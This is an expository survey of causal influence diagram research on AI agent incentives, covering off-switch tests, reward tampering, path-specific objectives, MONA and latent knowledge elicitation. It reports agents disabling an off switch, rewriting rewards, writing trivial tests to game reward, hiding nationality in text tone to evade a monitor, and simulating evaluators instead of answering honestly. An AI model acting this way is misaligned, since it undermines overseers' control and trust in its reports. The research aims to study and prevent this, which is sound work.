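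Two tests on small grids divided the algorithms in the same way. In one, the agent could disable an off switch that a supervisor might use to stop it. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy disabled the switch and avoided the whisky, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky. An algorithm that ignores interference with its actions does so even when the designer wants it to take the interference into account.

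The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for each state and action, and the test environments are tiny. Large neural networks may not follow the same pattern as closely. But the tests still show that an incentive in the true diagram may not appear in a trained agent's behavior, and that we need to know what the training process optimizes.

### Changes the agent knows about

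What an agent does also depends on whether it knows about a change to its environment when it chooses its policy. Hammond and colleagues call interventions that agents know about before choosing *pre-policy*, and those that happen after they have chosen *post-policy*. To calculate the effect of a pre-policy intervention, we change the model and then find the rational policies. For a post-policy intervention, we find the policies first and then change the model.

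In the earlier example, a firm follows a forecast that is right 80% of the time, and earns 2 for matching high demand and 1 for matching low demand. Suppose somebody fixes the forecast at "low". If the firm doesn't know, it always stocks for low demand and averages 0.5. If it knows, it ignores the forecast, always stocks for high demand and averages 1.

The two kinds of intervention can differ even when there is a single agent, although Hammond and colleagues describe them as essentially equivalent in that case. The firm's best policy, for example, depends on how reliable the forecast is. With several agents, the difference can be larger. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A hiring system sees only that decision and then decides whether to offer a job. In one equilibrium, the worker never goes to university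 and always gets a job, which is worth 5 to the worker, while the hiring system would reject any graduate.

If a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the hiring system isn't told, those who go don't get a job and average −1.5. The overall average is (5 − 1.5)/2 = 1.75. If the hiring system is told, it offers everybody a job because a degree no longer indicates temperament, and the overall average is 4.25. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends this distinction to interventions that only some of the agents can see.

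Value of information and value of control are pre-policy incentive concepts, while the other two, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, keep the policy fixed.

A response incentive is therefore the right concept for predicting how a system will react to an unexpected change after training. The value of control is more useful for predicting what a system would learn to do if it gained new powers and training continued.

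### What an agent must know in order to adapt

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, for a broad class of decision problems, an agent that handles many known changes well can't be wrong about the structure of its environment.

To see how the proof works, suppose X and Y are fair coins that match 90% of the time. Either X affects Y or Y affects X, and both cases produce the same data. An agent sees neither coin, predicts Y, and earns 1 if it is right. We tell the agent that someone will intervene, setting Y to 0 with probability q and otherwise setting X to 1.

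- If X affects Y, then Y is 1 with probability 0.9 × (1 − q). The best prediction is 1 as long as q is below 4/9, and 0 above that.
- If Y affects X, then Y is 1 with probability 0.5 × (1 − q). The best prediction is 0 for every q above zero.

An observer who varies q and sees the agent's prediction switch at 4/9 learns that X affects Y. The observer can also calculate the size of the effect from the switching point. When somebody sets X to 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.5/(1 − 4/9) = 0.9.

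Richens and Everitt generalize this. They consider interventions that apply a function to a variable's value, such as fixing or flipping it, possibly at random. They prove that an agent's optimal policies under all such interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects utility. If the agent is only nearly optimal, its policies determine an approximate model, which may miss weak arrows. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find nearly optimal policies.

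The theorem holds for almost all decision problems, and the exceptions are coincidental cases. For example, if X changes only how widely Y varies and utility depends only on the average of Y, no optimal policy reveals the arrow from X to Y.

The result rests on the demanding assumption that the agent can cope with interventions on every variable in the environment and knows which intervention has taken place. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect utility through the environment. This second assumption excludes Pair 1, where the reminder affects utility by bringing the customer back. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, because they use this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

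"Learned a causal model" here means that the agent's policy contains the same information as one. This partly solves the problem of mismatched structures, because we can use the true diagram to predict what a system will do if it adapts to all these changes. But if it was trained in a single environment, performing well there doesn't guarantee that its causal model has the right arrows.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, ask what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, which the agent can see, and fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. The goals are sequences of up to n sub-goals, and the agent reaches each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is an estimate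 that can be calculated from the agent's policy alone, then

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An observer can estimate P by repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent's action shows which goal it is more likely to achieve, and this depends on P. With P = 0.5, n = 50 and δ = 0.04, the estimate is within about 0.10 of the true value.

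In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of goals.

Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that cares only about the next step can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Even an agent that is optimal for every goal need not know the direction of an arrow between two variables that change in the same time step, because it can plan optimally without knowing this. Adapting to new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. If a user's interest and profile label changed in the same time step, as in Pair 2, an agent could be excellent at reaching every combination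 of the two and still not know which one causes the other.

The method recovers the environment's true probabilities, which may differ from what the agent believes. It doesn't show whether the agent uses them to plan. An agent that plans badly may know more than we can infer from its policy. Richens and colleagues assume a fully observed environment and leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues this line of work on robust decisions under uncertainty.

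### Agents that treat their own choices as evidence

Even an agent with a correct model may not choose actions by their effects. In Model 3B of Pair 3, users with notifications on click 0.4 more times than the average user, but only because keen users tend to switch them on. Suppose the app can now set notifications itself, and treats its own setting as evidence about how keen the user is. It would then give up as many as 0.4 clicks per user to switch notifications on. Half of its users would still be keen, so it would get 1.5 clicks per user as before, or a net 1.1 if it gave up the full 0.4.

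Conditioning predicts this agent's behavior, and the value of control does not. So why should incentive concepts use interventions?

Part of the answer is that the app that gives up 0.4 wrongly assumes its own settings are as informative as the settings users choose for themselves. This mistake has nothing to do with its decision theory. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the utility one should expect on learning that one has chosen it. The app has no record of keenness, so it would switch notifications on for keen and other users alike, and half of the users whose notifications it set would be keen. A careful evidential app would therefore expect 1.5 clicks. The probabilities from before the app could set notifications don't show whether its settings are as informative as users' own.

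In harder cases, an agent's choice really is evidence about something it does not affect. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take just that box. Someone who takes only the closed box can expect $990,000, and someone who takes both can expect $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and in either case taking both boxes gives $1,000 more than taking only the closed one.

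MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, model such cases with the mechanism nodes from earlier. The person's decision rule is a node that affects both the decision and how the predictor makes its prediction. An evidential agent conditions on its decision, which gives it information about its decision rule and so about the prediction. A causal agent intervenes on its decision, which cuts the link to the decision rule. An agent following functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule and considers how all instances of that rule should behave.

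| Theory | What the agent maximizes | What it needs to know | Newcomb's problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidential | $\mathbb E[U\mid D=d,\ \text{observations}]$ | probabilities, including those of decisions | takes one box |
| Causal | $\mathbb E[U\mid do(D=d),\ \text{observations}]$ | effects of setting the decision | takes both |
| Functional | $\mathbb E[U\mid do(\text{rule})]$ | effects of setting the decision rule | takes one box |

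These models assign probabilities to the agent's decision, which an influence diagram leaves unspecified, so they are not influence diagrams. An ordinary influence diagram therefore can't represent what an evidential agent learns from its own choice. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how a functional decision theory agent could learn the effects it needs to know. Nobody knows, in general, how to run an experiment that changes how a piece of source code behaves everywhere at once.

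The choice of decision theory may matter more for AI systems than for people, since developers can copy a program. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal agents defect, while evidential and functional agents cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier incentive analysis was about causal agents, and that agents with other decision theories will face different incentives. They suggest that researchers could use mechanism nodes to work out these incentives, but leave this to future work.

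The objection means we can't predict from the value of control alone what an evidential agent will pay for, but it doesn't change what control is worth. In Model 3B, an agent that pays 0.4 to set notifications ends up 0.4 worse off, whatever its reasons.

### Agents that are not optimal

Response incentives and instrumental control incentives are defined by what holds under every optimal policy, and real systems are rarely optimal. In Model 2, a recommender earns a bonus of 1 for matching its item to the user's label, so every optimal policy responds to the label. This would still be true if the bonus were 0.01, but a recommender that ignored the label would then lose only 0.005 on average, and training might well never correct this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in their plain-language introduction that the graphical analysis can show only whether an agent has an incentive to respond,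 not how strong that incentive is.

An imperfect learner is more likely to find the behavior an incentive predicts when the value of information or control is large, although this also depends on how hard the behavior is to discover.

### Several decisions and several agents

The definitions also assume a single decision. Everitt and colleagues say we can apply them to a longer interaction either by assuming that every decision except one follows a fixed policy, or by treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. The second approach works only for a single agent and doesn't show which decision an incentive belongs to. It can also fail when a learning algorithm doesn't optimize one consistent goal. Langlois and Everitt could not draw a complete single-decision diagram for Empirical Sarsa because its objective sometimes has no solution.

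Holding the other agents' policies fixed is a problem when those agents would adapt. Additional information can't hurt a single optimal agent, which is free to ignore it. But it can hurt an agent whose opponent knows the agent has it, because the opponent may respond, for example by becoming more cautious.

The actor-critic system from the previous section is another example. Suppose the actor has two actions, which earn 1 and 3. The critic has learned to score them 1 and 3, so the actor picks the second. Somebody then swaps the rewards. If the critic's scores are fixed, the actor continues to pick the second action. If the critic continues to learn, its scores follow the rewards and the actor switches to the first action. An analysis that holds the critic fixed does not predict this switch.

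Kenton and colleagues allow no rule to adapt except the agent's policy. The actor meets this condition while the critic is fixed, but not while the critic is learning. Everitt and colleagues have found a complete graphical test for the value of information when one agent makes several decisions and remembers enough of what it saw and did. They leave definitions and tests for multiple agents to future work.

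### Does the goal depend on the modeller?

All of this assumes that the system has a goal, which the diagram represents as a utility node. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is goal-directed. They mainly criticize the score in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which in their view measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

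One of their arguments is that it is generally very difficult to distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. If a mouse runs toward cheese, its goal could be to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, to claim the cheese for later or to stop being hungry.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to single-agent diagrams, which treat nothing outside the agent as a decision-maker. In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one mouse sees the other move away from the cheese, the other may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse has to reason about how the other reasons. Game theory can model this, but they point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions and require strong assumptions about what the agents know of each other.

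The second argument is right that single-agent analysis has a limited scope, and Everitt and colleagues make much the same point. The first is harder to answer. Incentive verdicts do depend on which variables the modeller records and what the modeller takes the utility to be. But they are not arbitrary, because once we have specified what the shop earns and a way to bring customers back, whether bringing them back raises its earnings is a fact about the shop.

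The utility node is more vulnerable when nobody has written down the goal, as with an animal or a trained neural network. Several goals can then fit everything the system has done and differ only in situations it has not yet met, just as the two shops of Pair 1 differ only in combinations that no policy produces. An experimenter can tell two of these goals apart by creating a situation where they differ, for example by offering the mouse cheese that it can't eat until tomorrow. This works for any two goals that the experimenter has thought of and can test, but some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

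## What does the causal reading add to the safety analysis of AI systems?

Designers of AI systems want to know not only which of its current options a system will choose, but also whether a recommender has an incentive to influence its users' opinions, and what to change if it does. Several proposed redesigns remove a causal path, so it matters whether that path exists.

### A recommender that changes its users

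In the clicks example, an optimal recommender shows provocative posts, which average 3.4 clicks instead of 2.2 and agitate 80% of users instead of 20%. The probabilities don't show whether agitation causes clicks or clicks cause agitation.

So far we have mostly assumed that agitation makes people click. Suppose instead that clicking agitates people, so that anyone who clicks three or four times ends up agitated and anyone who clicks less stays calm. If posts lead to the same numbers of clicks as before, every policy produces the same joint distribution of posts, moods and clicks. But agitation is now a side effect of clicking, so the recommender would get just as many clicks if we kept every user calm.

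The difference matters when designers try to stop the manipulation. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, which removes the incentive to change those opinions. The recommender still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it has reason to choose posts that suit the user.

In our example, an ideal predictor would give the number of clicks each post would get if it left users in the same mood as a calm post would.

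| Post | Actual clicks | Predicted clicks if agitation causes clicking | Predicted clicks if clicking causes agitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| calm | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| provocative | 3.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

If agitation causes clicking, the redesign makes calm posts the better choice. The share of agitated users falls from 80% to 20%, and the platform loses 1.2 clicks per user. If clicking causes agitation, the recommender keeps showing provocative posts and 80% of users still become agitated. In that case, designers who want to prevent agitation would have to change what they reward or restrict which posts the recommender can show.

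The redesign also depends on how the designers train the predictor. Kenton and colleagues pointed out that training it on past clicks can bring the incentive back. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if offered alone. This works when the influence passes from one post to the next, but not when a post agitates users and itself gets more clicks as a result. In the clicks example, a provocative post offered alone still gets 3.4 clicks, so the predictor would learn that number. To learn 1.6, it would need data from an experiment that sets users' moods directly.

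### Predicting grades

In the earlier example of a university that predicts applicants' grades, race affects the grade only through the high school. Suppose two racial groups are the same size, and 80% of group A and 20% of group B attend a good school. Suppose also that 90% of students from good schools get high grades, compared with 10% of the others. The predictor scores 1 for a correct prediction, so it predicts a high grade for everyone from a good school and a low grade for everyone else. It is right 90% of the time.

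Among applicants from the same school, the predictions do not differ by race, and knowing an applicant's race would not make them more accurate. A check that compares only these applicants would find no problem. A check on group averages would show that the predictor predicts high grades for 80% of group A and 20% of group B, but not whether race causes the difference.

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion that does concern causes. A policy is counterfactually fair with respect to a sensitive attribute A if, for every applicant who has the value a and the observed record $\mathbf{pa}^D$, changing the attribute to any other value a′ leaves the probabilities of each decision the same:

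$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'}=d\mid \mathbf{pa}^D,a)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D=d\mid \mathbf{pa}^D,a)$$

If applicants from group B had belonged to group A, at least 60% of them would have attended a different school and received a different prediction, so the predictor is counterfactually unfair. If a family's history instead determined both a child's race and school, and race had no effect on school, the same predictor would be counterfactually fair, even though all the probabilities could be the same.

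Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when that attribute has a response incentive. The result separates unfairness that the objective encourages from unfairness that is merely possible. The predictor in their example also sees gender, which has no bearing on grades. An optimal predictor might treat men and women differently when this does not affect accuracy, but it has no incentive to do so.

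The design change is to take the school record away from the predictor, which removes the response incentive on race.

| Predictor sees | Accuracy | Value of information of race | Response incentive on race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| school | 90% | 0 | yes |
| neither school nor race | 50% | 0.24 | no |

Removing the school makes the predictor counterfactually fair, but it also makes race useful for prediction, since a predictor given only race would be right 74% of the time. Everitt and colleagues recommend watching for this, because a predictor could get information about race from another input that correlates with it.

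A response incentive can be desirable. For example, designers may want a system to have one on its shutdown button, so that the system stops when somebody presses the button.

### Tampering with the reward

The recommender could raise its reward by changing the people who produce it, and other agents may be able to change the reward process itself. Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe three ways to do this in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*. An agent can rewrite the code of its reward function, influence the users whose feedback trains a learned reward model, or manipulate the inputs from which the reward function infers what has happened.

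Suppose a cleaning robot earns 5 by cleaning, but can also rewrite its reward function so that it pays 10 whatever the robot does. The joint distributions under the robot's policies are enough to predict that an optimal robot will rewrite the function. But the designers can't work out from these distributions which path the extra reward takes, and so what to change. They know the path because they built the robot. Its action changes the function, and the function determines the reward, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the function.

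*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out design principles against tampering with the reward function and against tampering with its inputs. Designers can combine these principles to prevent both kinds of tampering.

In one solution, current-RF optimization, the agent judges future outcomes by its current reward function. The robot's current function gives 5 for cleaning and nothing for rewriting the function, so the robot cleans. Another solution, uninfluenceable reward learning, bases the reward on a hidden quantity that the agent can estimate but not alter, such as what the user really wants. Researchers developed these solutions without formal causal analysis, but Everitt and colleagues point out that they all avoid the unwanted incentive by cutting causal links.

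The solutions have different drawbacks. With current-RF optimization, the robot may abandon today's plan tomorrow because its reward function has changed, and it has no incentive to learn a better one. Uninfluenceable reward learning requires the agent to infer something that nobody observes.

### Leaving a causal path out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop this idea into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of an environment *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easily harmed by deliberate action. A person's political views are an example, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them. An asset's price may be another, because the law can forbid a trading system from deliberately influencing it.

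Let Z be the delicate part and ā a default action. The agent chooses the action a that maximizes

$$\mathbb E\big[\,\mathcal U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}\big]$$

The objective gives Z the value it would have had after the default action, while everything else responds to the actual action. If the default is a calm post and Z is the user's agitation, the objective gives the predicted clicks in the recommender table. The definition of an instrumental control incentive uses the same nested potential response. An agent trained on this objective is optimal for a modified diagram where no path leads from the action to Z, so it has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

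When an agent acts more than once, experiments generally can't determine this objective. The rest of the environment affects utility both directly and through Z, which makes it a recanting witness. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three approximations:

- simulate how Z would develop under a trusted default policy;
- assume a rule for how Z develops on its own;
- hold Z at its present value.

An inaccurate approximation still removes the incentive as long as it doesn't depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Errors can therefore make the agent worse at its task without giving it a reason to manipulate Z. Farquhar and colleagues note that the recommender's frozen user model and current-RF optimization both hold Z at a fixed value.

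The first test of the method used an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. If the objective holds the person's position fixed, the short path gives no reward, so the agent takes the long path. In a version where 10% of the agent's moves were random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path because it was open, which brought its average reward to 1.43.

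The second test simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. All three approximations slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, though none stopped it. Simulating a default policy did slightly better than the other two. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, and an accurate one speeds it up by showing people the same topics more often.

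Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where stability fails because the content that most interests users, given their present views, could also radicalize them. This is the version of the clicks example where clicking causes agitation, and the path-specific objective would not help there either. They think designers can find evidence for stability but cannot easily prove it, and add that several earlier methods relied on it implicitly.

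### Rewarding one step at a time

To use a path-specific objective, designers have to decide which part of the environment to protect. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) instead cuts the paths from an agent's present action to all its later rewards. The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an agent gets a high reward through a sequence of steps that its designers would not want.

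In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each action to maximize the present reward plus the expected later rewards. In MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, it maximizes only

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must not base this estimate on what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues use influence diagrams to show that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on the present state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. They regard the recommender redesign as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment at all.

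In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, and then for the share of tests its code passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, more thorough tests. A model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code, so comparing only the measured rewards would have favored the model that wrote trivial tests.

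The method doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer whose approval it earns. It also will not learn good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, like AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which baffled top Go players. Farquhar and colleagues think current systems probably don't need the method and intend it for much more capable ones.

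### Answers that the evaluator can't check

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* examines the problem of training a capable AI agent to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things that its developers cannot observe.

In one of its examples, an agent judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an engineer evaluates its answers. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer it expects the engineer to consider correct. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, the two agents give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

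The paper's main theorem generalizes this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training. Then the method may produce an evaluation simulator, so it cannot guarantee an honest agent, even with perfect feedback in training.

The theorem depends on causal structure only slightly. Its proof needs two goals with the same optimal policies in every training situation, and another situation in which the goals conflict. We could state this with one list of probabilities for each situation. The problem resembles Pair 1, except that the goals differ instead of the environments. The causal diagram defines which situations are possible, because each new situation is an intervention that replaces some mechanisms and leaves the others alone. It also makes explicit that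 the reward cannot depend directly on anything the developers do not observe.

Two other theorems in the paper rely much more on causal structure. One states that honest agents are also truthful if they are capable enough and have enough information. The other states that if the evaluator makes training mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that adapts optimally is an evaluation simulator. Both use Richens and Everitt's result about what agents must know to adapt, and share its assumptions.

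The main theorem shows that an evaluation simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Designers therefore cannot rely on rewarding good answers unless something else favors honest agents. The paper suggests research on feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, but does not offer a solution.

Experimenters could look for an evaluation simulator outside training by changing something that misleads the engineer but does not affect whether the code is correct, such as a reassuring comment. An honest agent that understands the code would give the same answer with and without the comment, while an evaluation simulator would change its answer. This test only works for misleading features that the experimenters have thought of.

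### Changing one feature of a case

Farquhar and colleagues ran a test of this kind on language-model agents in another of their MONA experiments. The agents first rewrote artificial loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a second model penalized them for any mention of it. They then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The experimenters generated the data so that the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether the applicant had a positive cash flow only 70% of the time.

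Five training runs with each method produced agents that almost never triggered a penalty (less than 0.002 on a scale up to 1). The MONA agents scored about as high as an agent can without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored higher, which suggested that they were passing nationality on in some hidden way.

To check this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application, keeping everything else the same, including the decision that counted as correct. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same. The ordinary agents had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. In one example, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The Welsh applicant's summary praised the "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the English applicant's warned of "very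 little disposable income".

A test like this is relevant to response incentives because it changes a variable while the agent's policy stays fixed. It shows that a particular trained policy responds to nationality, but a response incentive exists only if every optimal policy must respond. In this experiment there is a separate reason to believe the incentive exists, because the experimenters made nationality the best guide to the correct decision. In general, a trained agent may respond to a feature it doesn't need, or fail to respond to one that would improve its decisions.

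A test that changes only the label can also miss unfairness. If we changed the race of the university's applicants but kept their schools, the predictions would stay the same, and the predictor would pass the test even though it is counterfactually unfair. To detect this, we would also have to change each applicant's school to what it would have been if their race had been different. A causal diagram shows which features to change along with race and which to leave alone.

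Average scores can also hide responses if the changes cancel out, as they did in Model 6. Comparing the two decisions for each applicant would reveal these responses, if the experimenters account for randomness in the model's output.

The test also does not establish whether the agent used the tone of the text as an instrument. To find out, we would have to cut the path from the text to the later reward and retrain the agent. Comparing the two training methods does roughly this. Under MONA, the reward for the loan decision no longer shapes how the agent writes the text, and the hidden signal does not appear.

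Another variant confirms that the path from outcome to approval matters. Farquhar and colleagues let a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used that decision as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent was still optimizing one step at a time, but its approval now depended on the outcome, and it again learned to signal nationality through tone.

### What a diagram leaves out

A graph alone gives only a yes-or-no answer, so the platform needs the numbers to decide whether the redesign is worth its cost.

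A causal graph can rule out an incentive in every model that fits it, but it can show only that an incentive is possible. For example, the MONA diagram guarantees that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later rewards. An ordinary agent, however, has an incentive on every later state only in some models, because a state may not affect the rewards that follow it.

Both verdicts depend on the diagram being right. Suppose the university's teachers mark men and women differently, and the diagram leaves this out. Gender would then help to predict grades, and an optimal predictor that sees gender could have an incentive to use it, but the analysis would still find no incentive. The calculation could not reveal the mistake, because it takes the diagram as given. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in causal diagrams.

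In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have a language model agent draw an influence diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it along the way. In a benchmark of 4,050 risky coding cases, agents based on GPT-4o refused 47% with this method, 31% with a prompt that stressed safety and 18% with a basic prompt. A program checks each diagram for structural faults such as cycles and disconnected parts. A diagram with a reversed arrow can still pass, because the right direction depends on what causes what in the world, not on the structure of the graph.
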